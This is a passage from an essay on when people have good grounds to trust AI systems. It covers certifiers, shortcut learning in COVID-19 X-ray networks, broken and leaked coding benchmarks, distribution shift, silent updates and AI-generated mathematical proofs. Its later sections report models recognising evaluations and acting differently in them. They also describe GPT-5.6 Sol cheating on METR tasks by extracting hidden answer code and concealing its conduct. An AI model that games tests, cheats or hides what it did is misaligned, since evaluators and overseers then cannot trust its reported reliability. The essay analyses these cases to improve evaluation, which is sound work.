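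Ferrario wants researchers to measure how well people's assessments of a system's trustworthiness match its actual trustworthiness. This will require new tests for deployed systems, since by his own account their actual trustworthiness is generally unknown.

### Grounds at second hand

Most people who rely on an AI system cannot run 200 trials or judge how well its developers worked, so they have to take someone else's word for its reliability. Individual experts vary in quality, and a layperson may have trouble telling which to believe. Schmidt and Blatt therefore think that users and the public should usually rely on certifiers, institutions that assess systems in standardised ways under the scrutiny of other experts. They consider it reasonable to trust such institutions in most cases, at least in liberal democracies, where free speech allows people to expose misconduct.

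How strongly a certificate supports a system's reliability depends on how often the certifier refuses defective systems. Suppose that 80 of every 100 systems submitted are sound and 20 are defective. A strict certifier passes 95 per cent of the sound systems and 10 per cent of the defective ones, which makes 76 sound and 2 defective, so a system it certifies has about a 97 per cent chance of being sound. A lax certifier passes all 100, so its certificate leaves the chance at 80 per cent. The two certificates may look exactly alike, and a police officer who knows nothing about the certifiers can't tell which one he has.

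Users therefore need some grounds for trusting the certifier, such as published standards or a record of rejecting bad systems, but they do not need to understand the systems themselves.

The certifiers do need to understand them, at least in outline. Schmidt and Blatt say developers should give certifiers a "construction model" that describes the system's crucial design choices, its main parts and how they work together, the problems the developers expect in particular uses, and what they have done about those problems. A certifier would learn from it that the radiation map assumes solid sources. She could then test the map with other kinds of source, or restrict the certificate to buildings where the assumption holds.

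A construction model is much less detailed than a survey of every step, so certifiers can use it even for systems that are essentially opaque. Schmidt and Blatt compare it to the technical documentation that the European Union's AI Act requires for general-purpose AI. They also recommend tests in use, comparable to clinical trials, because a construction model covers only the problems that the developers have thought of. Attackers may find others, and Schmidt and Blatt note that guarding against attacks may require continued testing after a system is in use.

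The certificate also has to cover the people who use the system. For the rescue robot, Schmidt and Blatt want certified training that teaches officers the map's limits and when to distrust it. If an update changes those limits, officers who rely on the old training will misjudge the map, even though both the training and the original software passed inspection.

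## Good grounds for trusting an unreliable system

Officers whose training predates a software update may have good grounds for trusting a map that is less reliable than they think. The same is true of the commuter who trusts a stopped clock. But clocks stop by accident, whereas learned systems often look more reliable than they are because of how people collect their training data, test them and update them. Some people who trusted such systems could not have known better, while others missed a warning they could have found.

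### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

In 2020, many researchers reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Their evidence was the networks' excellent scores on held-out X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built networks in the same way and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals.

COVID-19 was so new that researchers often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. To reproduce this, DeGrave and colleagues combined 112,120 negative X-rays from a single American hospital with 408 positive ones from a public repository that drew on scientific papers and websites. Any consistent difference between the two collections then separates infected from uninfected patients perfectly, even if it has nothing to do with their lungs. A network that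 uses such a difference has learned a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease.

DeGrave and colleagues trained some networks on these X-rays and others on a second dataset from the Valencia region of Spain. They measured performance by the area under the curve, the score Wu and Zhang used for their face classifier, on which guessing gets 0.5. The two groups scored 0.992 and 0.995 on held-out pictures from the dataset they were trained on, but 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset. DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Spanish data to cause less trouble, because its positive and negative pictures came from more similar sources.

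They describe the loss as half of the predictive performance, which makes sense if one counts from 0.5, the score for guessing. A score of 0.992 is 0.492 above that level, and 0.76 is 0.26 above it. The networks still ranked an infected patient above an uninfected one at least 70 per cent of the time. A news article by the researchers' own department, the Allen School (2021) at the University of Washington, says that accuracy fell by half, which makes the networks sound nearly useless.

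The held-out pictures could not reveal the problem because they came from the same two collections as the training pictures. A network should get a nearly perfect score on them whether it recognises the disease or the collection, so the score does not show which of the two it recognises.

After the test on other hospitals' pictures showed a problem, DeGrave and colleagues looked for the cause using saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the edges of the picture or the small marker that labels the left or right side of the body. The style of these markers differed between the collections.

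DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's. For the uninfected patient, the network's predicted probability of infection rose from about one in a million to about one in two (log odds of −13.86 to −0.01). For the infected patient, it fell only from nearly 100 per cent to about 99 per cent, so other features of the X-ray also affected the output. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive X-rays, also raised the output.

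Other explanations of the drop fit the evidence less well. Simpler networks lost as much performance as complex ones, which suggests that complexity was not the cause. Some of the Spanish patients may also have tested positive without showing any signs in their lungs, but the drop remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted such signs. They conclude that the networks responded to genuine signs of disease, but that these signs accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

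Removing the markers would not have been enough. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, show that the contrast and sharpness of an X-ray, which depend on the machine and its settings, can also serve as shortcuts. Success at another hospital doesn't prove that a network has learned about the disease either. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a network that can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray can use it to improve its predictions in both.

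### Right for the wrong reasons

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that we should not trust a network that uses a shortcut, even if the shortcut works everywhere and the network is therefore reliable. He imagines a version of the X-ray network that is highly accurate in use even though it relies partly on the space above a patient's shoulders. A doctor may be justified in believing its results, most of which are true, but Vandenburgh thinks she may not know that they are true.

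He compares her to someone who looks at a clock stopped at 8:14 when the time happens to be 8:14. This person's belief about the time is true, and he has good reason for it, but he is right by luck. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who used them in 1963 to argue that a justified true belief is not always knowledge.

Vandenburgh uses the safety condition to explain what is missing. Under this condition, a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. More exactly, the belief must be true in every nearby possible world (a complete way things could have been) in which the person holds it. If the person in front of the clock had looked a minute later, they would have formed the same belief, and it would have been false. For a learned system, the nearby worlds that matter are those in which it gives the same output.

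Vandenburgh warns that the distance between two pictures is a poor guide to which worlds are nearby. A patient could easily have stood a few centimetres to the left, which might have changed nearly every pixel. The distance would be zero if a hacker had replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, but that possibility is remote. These examples also count against using the distance between pictures alone to choose the range of cases for a reliability figure.

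Vandenburgh uses a well-known legal example to argue that knowledge matters for trust. A bus has caused a crash, and the Blue Bus company runs 80 per cent of the buses in the city. Someone who always blamed the largest company in such cases would usually be right, but a court should not hold Blue Bus liable on that basis, because the statistic doesn't bear directly on which bus caused the crash. Vandenburgh thinks a learned system may offer only this kind of statistical evidence. If so, its users should keep inquiring and not act on its output alone.

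He also reports the reliabilist reply, which he finds in Mishra's work. Evidence that a system responds to odd features is a problem only if responding to them leads to errors in practice. On this view, the actual X-ray networks were flawed simply because they did badly in other hospitals, and we don't need a theory of knowledge to say so.

This reply works for the actual networks, but the dispute is about systems whose shortcuts continue to work, and Vandenburgh's position on those has a difficulty. He says that a classifier that tells gulls from warblers partly by whether there is water in the picture may be very reliable, but that its results are unsafe because it would call a warbler in front of the same water a gull. Elsewhere he says that doctored pictures do not threaten knowledge unless someone is likely to use them, since unlikely situations are remote. If warblers near water are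 just as unlikely, it is hard to see why they should count as nearby situations, and if they are common, they also lower the classifier's reliability.

Vandenburgh suggests that a world is nearby if its probability, given the output, is above some threshold. This brings safety close to reliability over the cases people actually meet, but safety is still more demanding than a high average, because one fairly likely kind of error is enough to make a belief unsafe.

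Whether or not the doctor has knowledge, a hidden shortcut affects her grounds for predicting what will happen next. She thinks the network responds to the lungs, so she would see no reason to worry if the hospital changed how patients stand for their X-rays. The discovery that an irrelevant feature influences a system is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the system makes mistakes. Vandenburgh illustrates this with a small formula, where x and y are each 0 or 1 and the system has to report x:

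z = x + 0.3xy

The system reports 1 if z is greater than 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3, and if x is 0, z is 0. An explanation of the output might reasonably mention y, which affects z, but the system is always right about x.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

A good test result can also mislead because of the test itself. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for AI programming, consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before it was fixed. It then changes the code, and succeeds if the new code passes tests the model cannot see.

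People had good reasons to trust the benchmark. OpenAI released it in 2024 as an improved version of an older one, after experts had filtered out problems they judged faulty. Three experts reviewed each of the 1,699 problems. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It had audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them.

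That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors chose difficult problems to audit. They found about 82 faulty problems, which is 16.4 per cent of the 500, and the 362 they did not audit may include others.

Most of the faults made correct solutions fail. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description. Another problem described only one of three bugs that the original programmers had fixed together, but the tests checked all three. Such faults make a system look less reliable than it is, so they don't give anyone a reason to trust an unreliable one.

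Leaked answers have the opposite effect. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI had its model GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The overly strict tests helped detect leaks, because a model that supplies a name it wasn't given may well have seen it before.

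Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of new problems, but its training data included the answers to 40 per cent of the problems on a test, and it gets all of those right. Its score is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.76. Because those problems were not held out from training, the score overstates how well the model solves new ones. Someone who relies on it will expect the model to solve 76 per cent of her own new problems, when it will solve about 60 per cent.

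OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public problems. It later audited that one too, and retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 problems as suspicious. AI agents then investigated them under a researcher's supervision, and this review found 200 broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Software engineers, five to each problem, judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. The best models' pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

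By these figures, the leading model passed at least 105 broken problems. Its pass rate of 80.3 per cent amounts to about 587 problems, and the engineers counted only 482 as sound. For about 69 problems, the fault the engineers named most often was that the tests checked too little and let incomplete solutions through. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 problems with other faults, such as tests that required something the description left out.

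Models may have guessed some of these details correctly and remembered or copied others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Even a pass on a sound problem may mean less than it seems to. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked people who maintain software projects whether they would accept changes written by AI agents. Four developers from three projects reviewed 296 changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests,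 even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their own decisions.

The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike a human programmer, could not revise their work after feedback, so METR does not claim to have found a basic limit to what they can do. But a manager who took a 60 per cent score to mean that 60 per cent of an agent's changes would be ready to use might have found that only about 30 per cent were.

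### When the cases change

The X-ray networks were given unfamiliar images as soon as they were used outside their own data. Other systems do well at first, but the cases they are used on later change. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives examples of how this distribution shift can happen in a hospital. New record-keeping software may format the same information differently. Wealthier people may move into the area and bring a different pattern of illness. A celebrity's diagnosis with a rare condition may lead many more people to see a doctor about it.

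The system's good track record may have been deserved before such a change, but the longer the record is, the more slowly its overall accuracy falls afterwards. Suppose a system was right in 9,500 of its first 10,000 cases, and then a change in the patients lowered its accuracy to 70 per cent. After 500 more cases, it will have been right about 9,850 times out of 10,500, or 93.8 per cent. Looking at only the last 500 cases would show the drop to 70 per cent, provided that the hospital had found out by then which results were right.

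Sometimes a shift brings a kind of case that used to be too rare to matter. Vandenburgh imagines a detector that can tell COVID-19 patients from healthy people but mistakes SARS, another disease, for COVID-19. Suppose it flags everyone who has either disease and nobody else. If a hospital sees 100 patients with COVID-19 and one with SARS, 100 of the 101 positive results are right. If an outbreak raises the number of SARS patients to 50, only 100 of 150 are right. The doctors could not tell from their earlier evidence that the share of correct positives had fallen.

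Vandenburgh thinks that during the outbreak even the correct positive results don't give the doctors knowledge, since any of those patients could easily have been one with SARS. He compares this to Goldman's story about a man driving through an area full of fake barns. The man happens to look at one of the few real barns and correctly believes that it is a barn, but he doesn't know that it is.

A system can warn its users about some unfamiliar cases. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, argue that a high average score is not enough to justify relying on an individual prediction. Their program therefore searches the training data for cases similar to each new input. It reports "I know" if all the similar cases have the label that the network predicts, "I may know" if their labels conflict but include the predicted one, and "I don't know" if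 it finds no similar cases.

This should help with inputs unlike anything in training, but less with a SARS patient whose X-ray looks like a typical COVID-19 X-ray. It might also fail to expose a shortcut, because the similar training pictures could share the misleading marker.

### When the system changes

Developers often respond to a shift by updating the system, either training it further or retraining it on newer data. This may restore its performance, but the user's evidence was about the old version. Hatherley cites research that adding training data can sometimes reduce overall accuracy, or accuracy for the group a system serves worst. Even training on the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different system.

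As a result, two patients with the same symptoms and history might receive different diagnoses because the system was updated between them. The same could happen at two hospitals whose copies of the system have had separate updates. Hatherley calls it "update opacity" when users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system's reasoning or behaviour. The doctor cannot assume that the newer diagnosis is the better one, and she could not learn what has changed from an explanation of the current version alone.

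Even an update that improves a system can harm its users. People learn from experience when to rely on the system, and Hatherley cites work by Bansal and colleagues in which updates disrupted this understanding. The combined performance of people and systems dropped sharply and recovered only once people had adjusted.

Suppose a system is wrong about ten of every 100 patients, all with an unusual bone structure, and right about the other 90. Their doctor has learned to ignore it for those ten and is right about nine of them herself. Together they are right about 99 patients. An update then makes the system right about all ten unusual patients but wrong about six of the others. If the doctor carries on as before, the results are:

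| | **Old version** | **New version** |
|---|---|---|
| System alone | 90 right | 94 right |
| Doctor on the ten unusual patients | 9 right | 9 right |
| Doctor on the other 90, following the system | 90 right | 84 right |
| Doctor and system together | 99 right | 93 right |

An accurate notice that the new version scores four points higher would give her no reason to change her habits, because she would need to know where the new errors are. If the developer updates the system without telling anyone, she does not even have a reason to look for them.

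### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A test result is evidence of how a system behaves in use only if the system behaves the same way in both settings. Language models may behave differently in tests, because a test often looks different from real work. Researchers call a model's ability to tell the two apart "evaluation awareness". Recent studies measure how well models distinguish test cases from real ones, and some system cards, the documents developers publish about new models, report how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested.

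In one problem from OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, for example, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the real project had introduced this setting in about the right version, and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The prediction was correct, although the model could not see the tests. An ordinary user with the same request would have had no hidden tests and may not have wanted the setting.

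A model that makes fewer mistakes when it recognises a test can appear much more reliable than it is. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 5 per cent of real cases and of test cases it doesn't recognise, but never in the 80 per cent of test cases it does recognise. Its error rate in the test is then 0.20 × 0.05, or 1 per cent. In 200 independent test cases, it will make about two mistakes on average, compared with about ten in 200 real cases. It has a 13 per cent chance of a perfect score on the test, while a model that made mistakes in 5 per cent of all cases would almost never get one.

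If the model recognised every test case, it would get a perfect score no matter how many cases the testers used. Test cases closer to real work would help, and so would checks on how the model performs in actual use.

A model might recognise every test and still behave the same way everywhere, so a high recognition rate shows only that a test could be misleading. To find out whether it is, testers need to compare the model's behaviour in recognised and unrecognised cases. A difference in behaviour doesn't have to involve any intention to deceive. Training might have made the model more careful with neat, exam-like questions than with the untidy ones that people actually ask.

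### Who could have known

Renée, the demon's victim, can't discover her situation, because every check she makes is another experience that the demon produces. Nobody makes all the evidence about an AI system agree in this way. The X-ray networks did well on held-out pictures but failed on pictures from elsewhere. People can usually find such a problem by looking for a different kind of evidence, but the person who relies on the system may not be able to do so.

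The doctor whose system was silently updated is the most like Renée. The old version has a good record in the doctor's own use, and she has seen no sign that anything has changed, so she has good grounds for relying on the system as she always has. The developer does not, because it knows about the update.

Goldman's condition on defeat, which covers only the evidence people already have, is useful for judging the other cases. The researchers who compiled the X-ray data knew that their positive and negative images came from different collections. They only had to think about what a network could learn from this. DeGrave and colleagues mention a precedent, an earlier study in which networks could detect pneumonia from differences in the text on X-rays. The shortage of data early in the pandemic was a good excuse for using the available data, but not for being confident in the scores.

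*A Literature Review on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* examines 23 studies of AI for diagnosing COVID-19 from medical images. The most helpful check would have been to test the systems on an independent dataset, but only seven studies did this, including just one of the 11 that used chest X-rays.

A doctor who had read only the published scores might have had better grounds for trusting the networks than the researchers who built them because, unlike them, she didn't know the fact that undermined the scores. A hospital that planned to use a network on patients would have had less excuse for trusting it, because it should have asked where the pictures came from. Few hospitals seem to have been misled. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent, partly because hospitals are wary of liability. At least one model, COVID-Net, did reach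 several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

People who relied on SWE-bench Verified in 2024 had stronger grounds for trust. Experts had reviewed it carefully, and readers of the scores could not be expected to repeat that work. But they could have known that the answers were public, which was a reason to discount a high score somewhat, even if they could not say by how much.

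OpenAI's grounds for recommending SWE-bench Pro are harder to judge. Its own search had found fewer and less serious leaks there than in the older benchmark. But it had just learned that expert review could miss many faults in problems of this type, and it audited the new benchmark only after recommending it. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post, reports an independent audit of the whole set in which 15 to 24 per cent of the problems were unsolvable. The post dates OpenAI's recommendation to "yesterday", so the warning seems to have been public almost at once.

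CAIS, an organisation that tracks AI progress, also adopted the new benchmark for its public dashboard because it expected a clearer signal of advanced coding ability (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). A programmer who saw two such organisations endorse the benchmark had good second-hand grounds for trusting it, but she no longer had them if she then read the independent audit and ignored it.

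Anyone who knows that networks learn shortcuts, that answers leak and that cases change should allow for these possibilities even without a specific warning. The reliability she expects will then be lower than the test score, as it was for the commander. If the system turns out to be much worse than its score, she may still have had good grounds for trusting it somewhat, but not for believing the score.

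## Reliable systems that nobody has good grounds to trust

The walker who identifies birds with an app is in the opposite position to someone misled by a good test score. Her app is nearly always right, but she has never checked it, has seen no tests of it and knows nothing about its makers. When it labels a small greenish bird "chiffchaff", she believes it.

This makes her an AI version of Norman, the clairvoyant who believes his accurate hunches without any evidence that they are accurate. But she knows that her belief comes from a machine, she has a rough idea of how people make such machines, and she could test this one. Perhaps these differences give her the grounds that Norman lacks.

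### A clairvoyant in an app

The walker knows that her belief comes from an app, but this helps less than one might expect, because she doesn't know whether the app is any good. She understands the sign she gets, the word "chiffchaff", whereas Norman, in Beddor's example, doesn't understand the ringing in his ears. But she doesn't know how often the app is right when it displays that word.

Goldman thought Norman ignores evidence against his psychic power, but the walker has no such evidence against her app, because she knows that phones can recognise birds. Her case is therefore a better test of BonJour's objection than Norman's is. If her belief is unjustified, it must be because she lacks evidence for the app's reliability. On Goldman's theory, her belief is justified. Many people would probably agree, but they may be imagining grounds that she doesn't have, such as good reviews or a well-known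 maker.

Her knowledge of how people make such apps is weak evidence that this one is reliable. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, thinks the general track record of deep learning, the method behind today's neural networks, clearly could not justify relying on a particular network. This is partly because nobody has a record of the countless failed attempts to train one. The walker only needs to know about apps that reached users, but she has no record of those either.

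Suppose, given what she has read, there is a 40 per cent chance that her app names the right bird 95 per cent of the time, and a 60 per cent chance that it does so only half the time. Its expected reliability is then 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.68. She is nearly certain that the bird is a chiffchaff, but she only has grounds to treat the app's answer as a decent suggestion.

The walker could test the app, but that gives her no grounds to trust it until she does. Norman could also have tested his power, by looking up where the president was. Her test would be easy. If she photographs ten birds she already knows and the app gets them all right, then by Bayes's theorem the probability that it is the better kind of app rises from 40 to 99.8 per cent, and its expected reliability rises to about 0.95.

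However, she wants the app for birds she doesn't know. Duede gives two reasons why success on test cases may not carry over to new ones. Developers can often train several networks that do equally well in tests but behave very differently in use. Also, unusual cases can be common as a group even if each kind is rare. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual photograph, each accounting for one in 10,000 photographs people take. Together they make up a tenth of all photographs, but a test of 500 photographs will include only about 49 of the kinds.

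Duede concludes that a test record alone cannot justify belief in a network's reliability. He also denies that we can justify this belief in the ways we do for more familiar sources. A mercury thermometer works by a lawlike physical process, and a simulation follows a procedure based on theory, but scientists cannot point to either in a trained network. He thinks the reasons for trusting human experts don't apply to networks either. He still believes scientists can be justified in relying on networks, but argues that this requires a new kind of justification.

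This is too strong if it means that test records provide no grounds for trust. The police commander who allowed for a mismatch between her trial and real incidents still expected her officer to be right more than 90 per cent of the time. But Duede is right that she couldn't work out from the record alone how large an allowance to make.

### When ability outruns the tests

Professional testers also run out of cases they can use. METR measures AI agents by their 50 per cent time horizon. It gives an agent tasks, mostly in software, for which it has estimated how long a skilled person would need. It then fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half, so an agent with a ten-hour horizon fails at half of ten-hour tasks. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on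 Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon measures human working time, not how long the agent can run.

METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, because only five of the 228 are that long. If an agent completed all five, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45 per cent, by the same calculation as for the commander's 200 buildings. We could not tell from the test whether the agent would almost never fail at such tasks or would fail at two in five. Adding enough long tasks would be slow, since a skilled person needs at least two working days for each.

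METR (2026) had a further problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts:

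| **How METR counted cheating** | **Estimated horizon** | **95% confidence interval** |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which partly explains why the second interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the results to a scale that shows 130 pounds when a person is barefoot and over 3,000 when she wears boots. METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust.

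The values partly measure different things. Someone who wants the model to do the work as instructed should count cheating as failure, so 11.3 hours is the relevant estimate, though still a rough one. An attempt in which the model cheated is little help to someone who wants to know what it could do without cheating. The model may be able to complete week-long tasks honestly, but METR's test could not have established that.

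METR did have indirect grounds for a more modest claim. It concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR reports that this review did not lead it to change its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

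METR also expects good behaviour to become harder to interpret. It was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's misbehaviour, which included concealing what it had done. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to evade detection. The model might also be well behaved, and therefore reliable, but METR would have trouble finding good grounds to say so.

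### Checking the answer instead of the process

People can also get grounds for a belief without judging the system. Suppose an unknown program outputs "8,051 = 83 × 97". Anyone can multiply the two numbers and see that this is right. Their belief is then based on the multiplication, so it doesn't matter whether the program is usually right or picks numbers at random.

Duede argues that if scientists can verify a network's outputs independently, it doesn't matter for their knowledge that they cannot follow how it works. They can often do this when the network does work that people understand but find slow, such as identifying galaxies. The network's opacity becomes a problem when scientists treat the output itself as a claim about the world and could justify it only by evaluating the process behind it.

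The argument depends on how good the check is. Suppose the system is right with probability r, and the check accepts every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then:

r / (r + (1 − r)f)

| **System is right** | **Check accepts 1 in 1,000 wrong answers** | **Check accepts 1 in 10 wrong answers** |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 99.1% | 52.6% |
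| 60% of the time | 99.9% | 93.8% |
| 95% of the time | over 99.9% | 99.5% |

With the strict check, accepted answers are almost always right, even if the system is wrong nine times out of ten. A bad system only makes the user discard more answers. With the lax check, the system's reliability matters a great deal. A person can therefore ignore the process only if she has good grounds to think her check rarely accepts a wrong answer.

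### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics should be a good field for this approach, because a written proof gives the reasons for its conclusion. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an internal AI model (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). They concern 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects.

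Outsiders had little basis for judging the model itself, because OpenAI had not released it and had published only the model's successes. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks OpenAI should also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which number in the thousands, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

Readers would also need to know how often the model presents a false proof as a complete one. The prompt may have encouraged it to do so. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi reports that the prompt told the model to present a full solution even if nobody had solved the problem.

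Checking the manuscripts by reading them takes expertise and a lot of time. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, went through 30 of the manuscripts on number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found only seven relevant and only one formally verified. Even specialists find some of the papers hard to follow. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

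For about 42 per cent of the main results, OpenAI also published a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The other results have only a written argument. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two depended on that argument. According to thezvi, the three came from a group of papers without Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs.

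Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without Lean proofs. The success of the Lean-checked results is poor evidence for the rest. Nobody can write a valid Lean proof of a false statement, so the false results all end up in the unchecked group. Suppose 95 of every 100 main results are correct, including the 42 with Lean proofs. Then 53 of the other 58 are correct, or about 91 per cent, and a reader cannot tell which five are wrong.

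*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI-based program for refereeing papers, which found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. Someone who had believed those conclusions because of the papers was right, but had weaker grounds than she thought.

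An earlier batch of results has held up well so far. In August, OpenAI published ten results, formalised the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness (*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of these results and found no confirmed substantive error remaining in a principal result. They do not claim to have reconstructed all ten proofs. This is a good record for formalised work, but only weak evidence for the October results that OpenAI published without Lean proofs.

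Readers could also easily get a false impression of what other people had checked. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described the October results as confirmed by OpenAI's new advisory group of mathematicians. But according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the group stressed that its participation did not validate the results. Someone who read only Engadget's article would have had mistaken second-hand grounds for trusting them.

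### What a Lean check establishes

If Lean accepts a proof, then barring a bug in Lean itself, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions it uses. But the formal statement may not be the theorem mathematicians had in mind. For example, Lean will accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square. There are no such numbers, so the statement is true but worthless. A real formalisation can go wrong in a similar way if someone adds a condition that excludes the difficult cases.

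Experts often make mistakes in formal statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes a project in which people formalised and reviewed 50 theorem statements by hand. They then had AI models search for errors, checked the findings, and found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven other cases, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. FormalConjectures, a repository of 3,604 formal statements, has had 511 corrections of mistakes in formalisation.

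A Lean check still saves the reader a great deal of work, because she only has to understand the formal statement and the definitions behind it to find out what Lean has verified. These are usually much shorter than the proof, which can run to hundreds of pages.

However, the check does not verify the accompanying paper. In September, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, along with a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the two and finds that the Lean code often has stronger conditions on functions' derivatives than the corresponding results in OpenAI's paper. One mismatch concerns an estimate in Lemma 8.6.

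The mismatch probably does not affect the theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led a study of the proof, thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Readers therefore have good grounds to believe the theorem but weaker grounds to believe the paper's argument.

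### When nobody can check the output

On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of modern physics. It did not release the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof and wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. Until then, everyone else has to judge the claim by its source. The proof may be flawless, but OpenAI's record does not give the public good grounds to be confident of that.

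Sometimes the answer isn't available to anyone. SmartCredit's low score led the bank to refuse Lucie a mortgage, so nobody will ever find out whether she would have repaid it. People can check a forecast of next year's floods only after they have had to act on it.

In other cases, people could check the output, but it would take too long. Suppose a job takes D hours to do and its result takes C hours to check. The system is right with probability r, and if the user finds that the result is wrong, she does the job herself. With the system, she spends this long on average:

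C + (1 − r)D

This is less than D only if C is less than rD. Suppose the job takes ten hours and the system is right 80 per cent of the time. With a one-hour check, she spends three hours on average. With a nine-hour check, she spends 11 hours on average, one more than if she had done the job herself. She would save the most time by accepting the result unchecked, but then she needs good grounds for thinking that the system is reliable.

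She can get such grounds by thoroughly checking a random sample of results. The sample has to be random because the results that are harder to verify might be worse, as with the manuscripts that have no Lean proofs. The sample is evidence about the process that produced the results, so it becomes less useful if the cases or the system change.

If she cannot check even a sample, she has to rely on other evidence about the process, such as how developers built the system and what data they used. These are among the indicators that computational reliabilism recommends. Lucie's bank could do better by lending to a few low-scoring applicants chosen at random and seeing how many repay. It still wouldn't learn whether Lucie would have repaid her mortgage, but it would have better grounds for deciding how far to trust low scores like hers.

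## A system's estimate of its own reliability, and what users make of it

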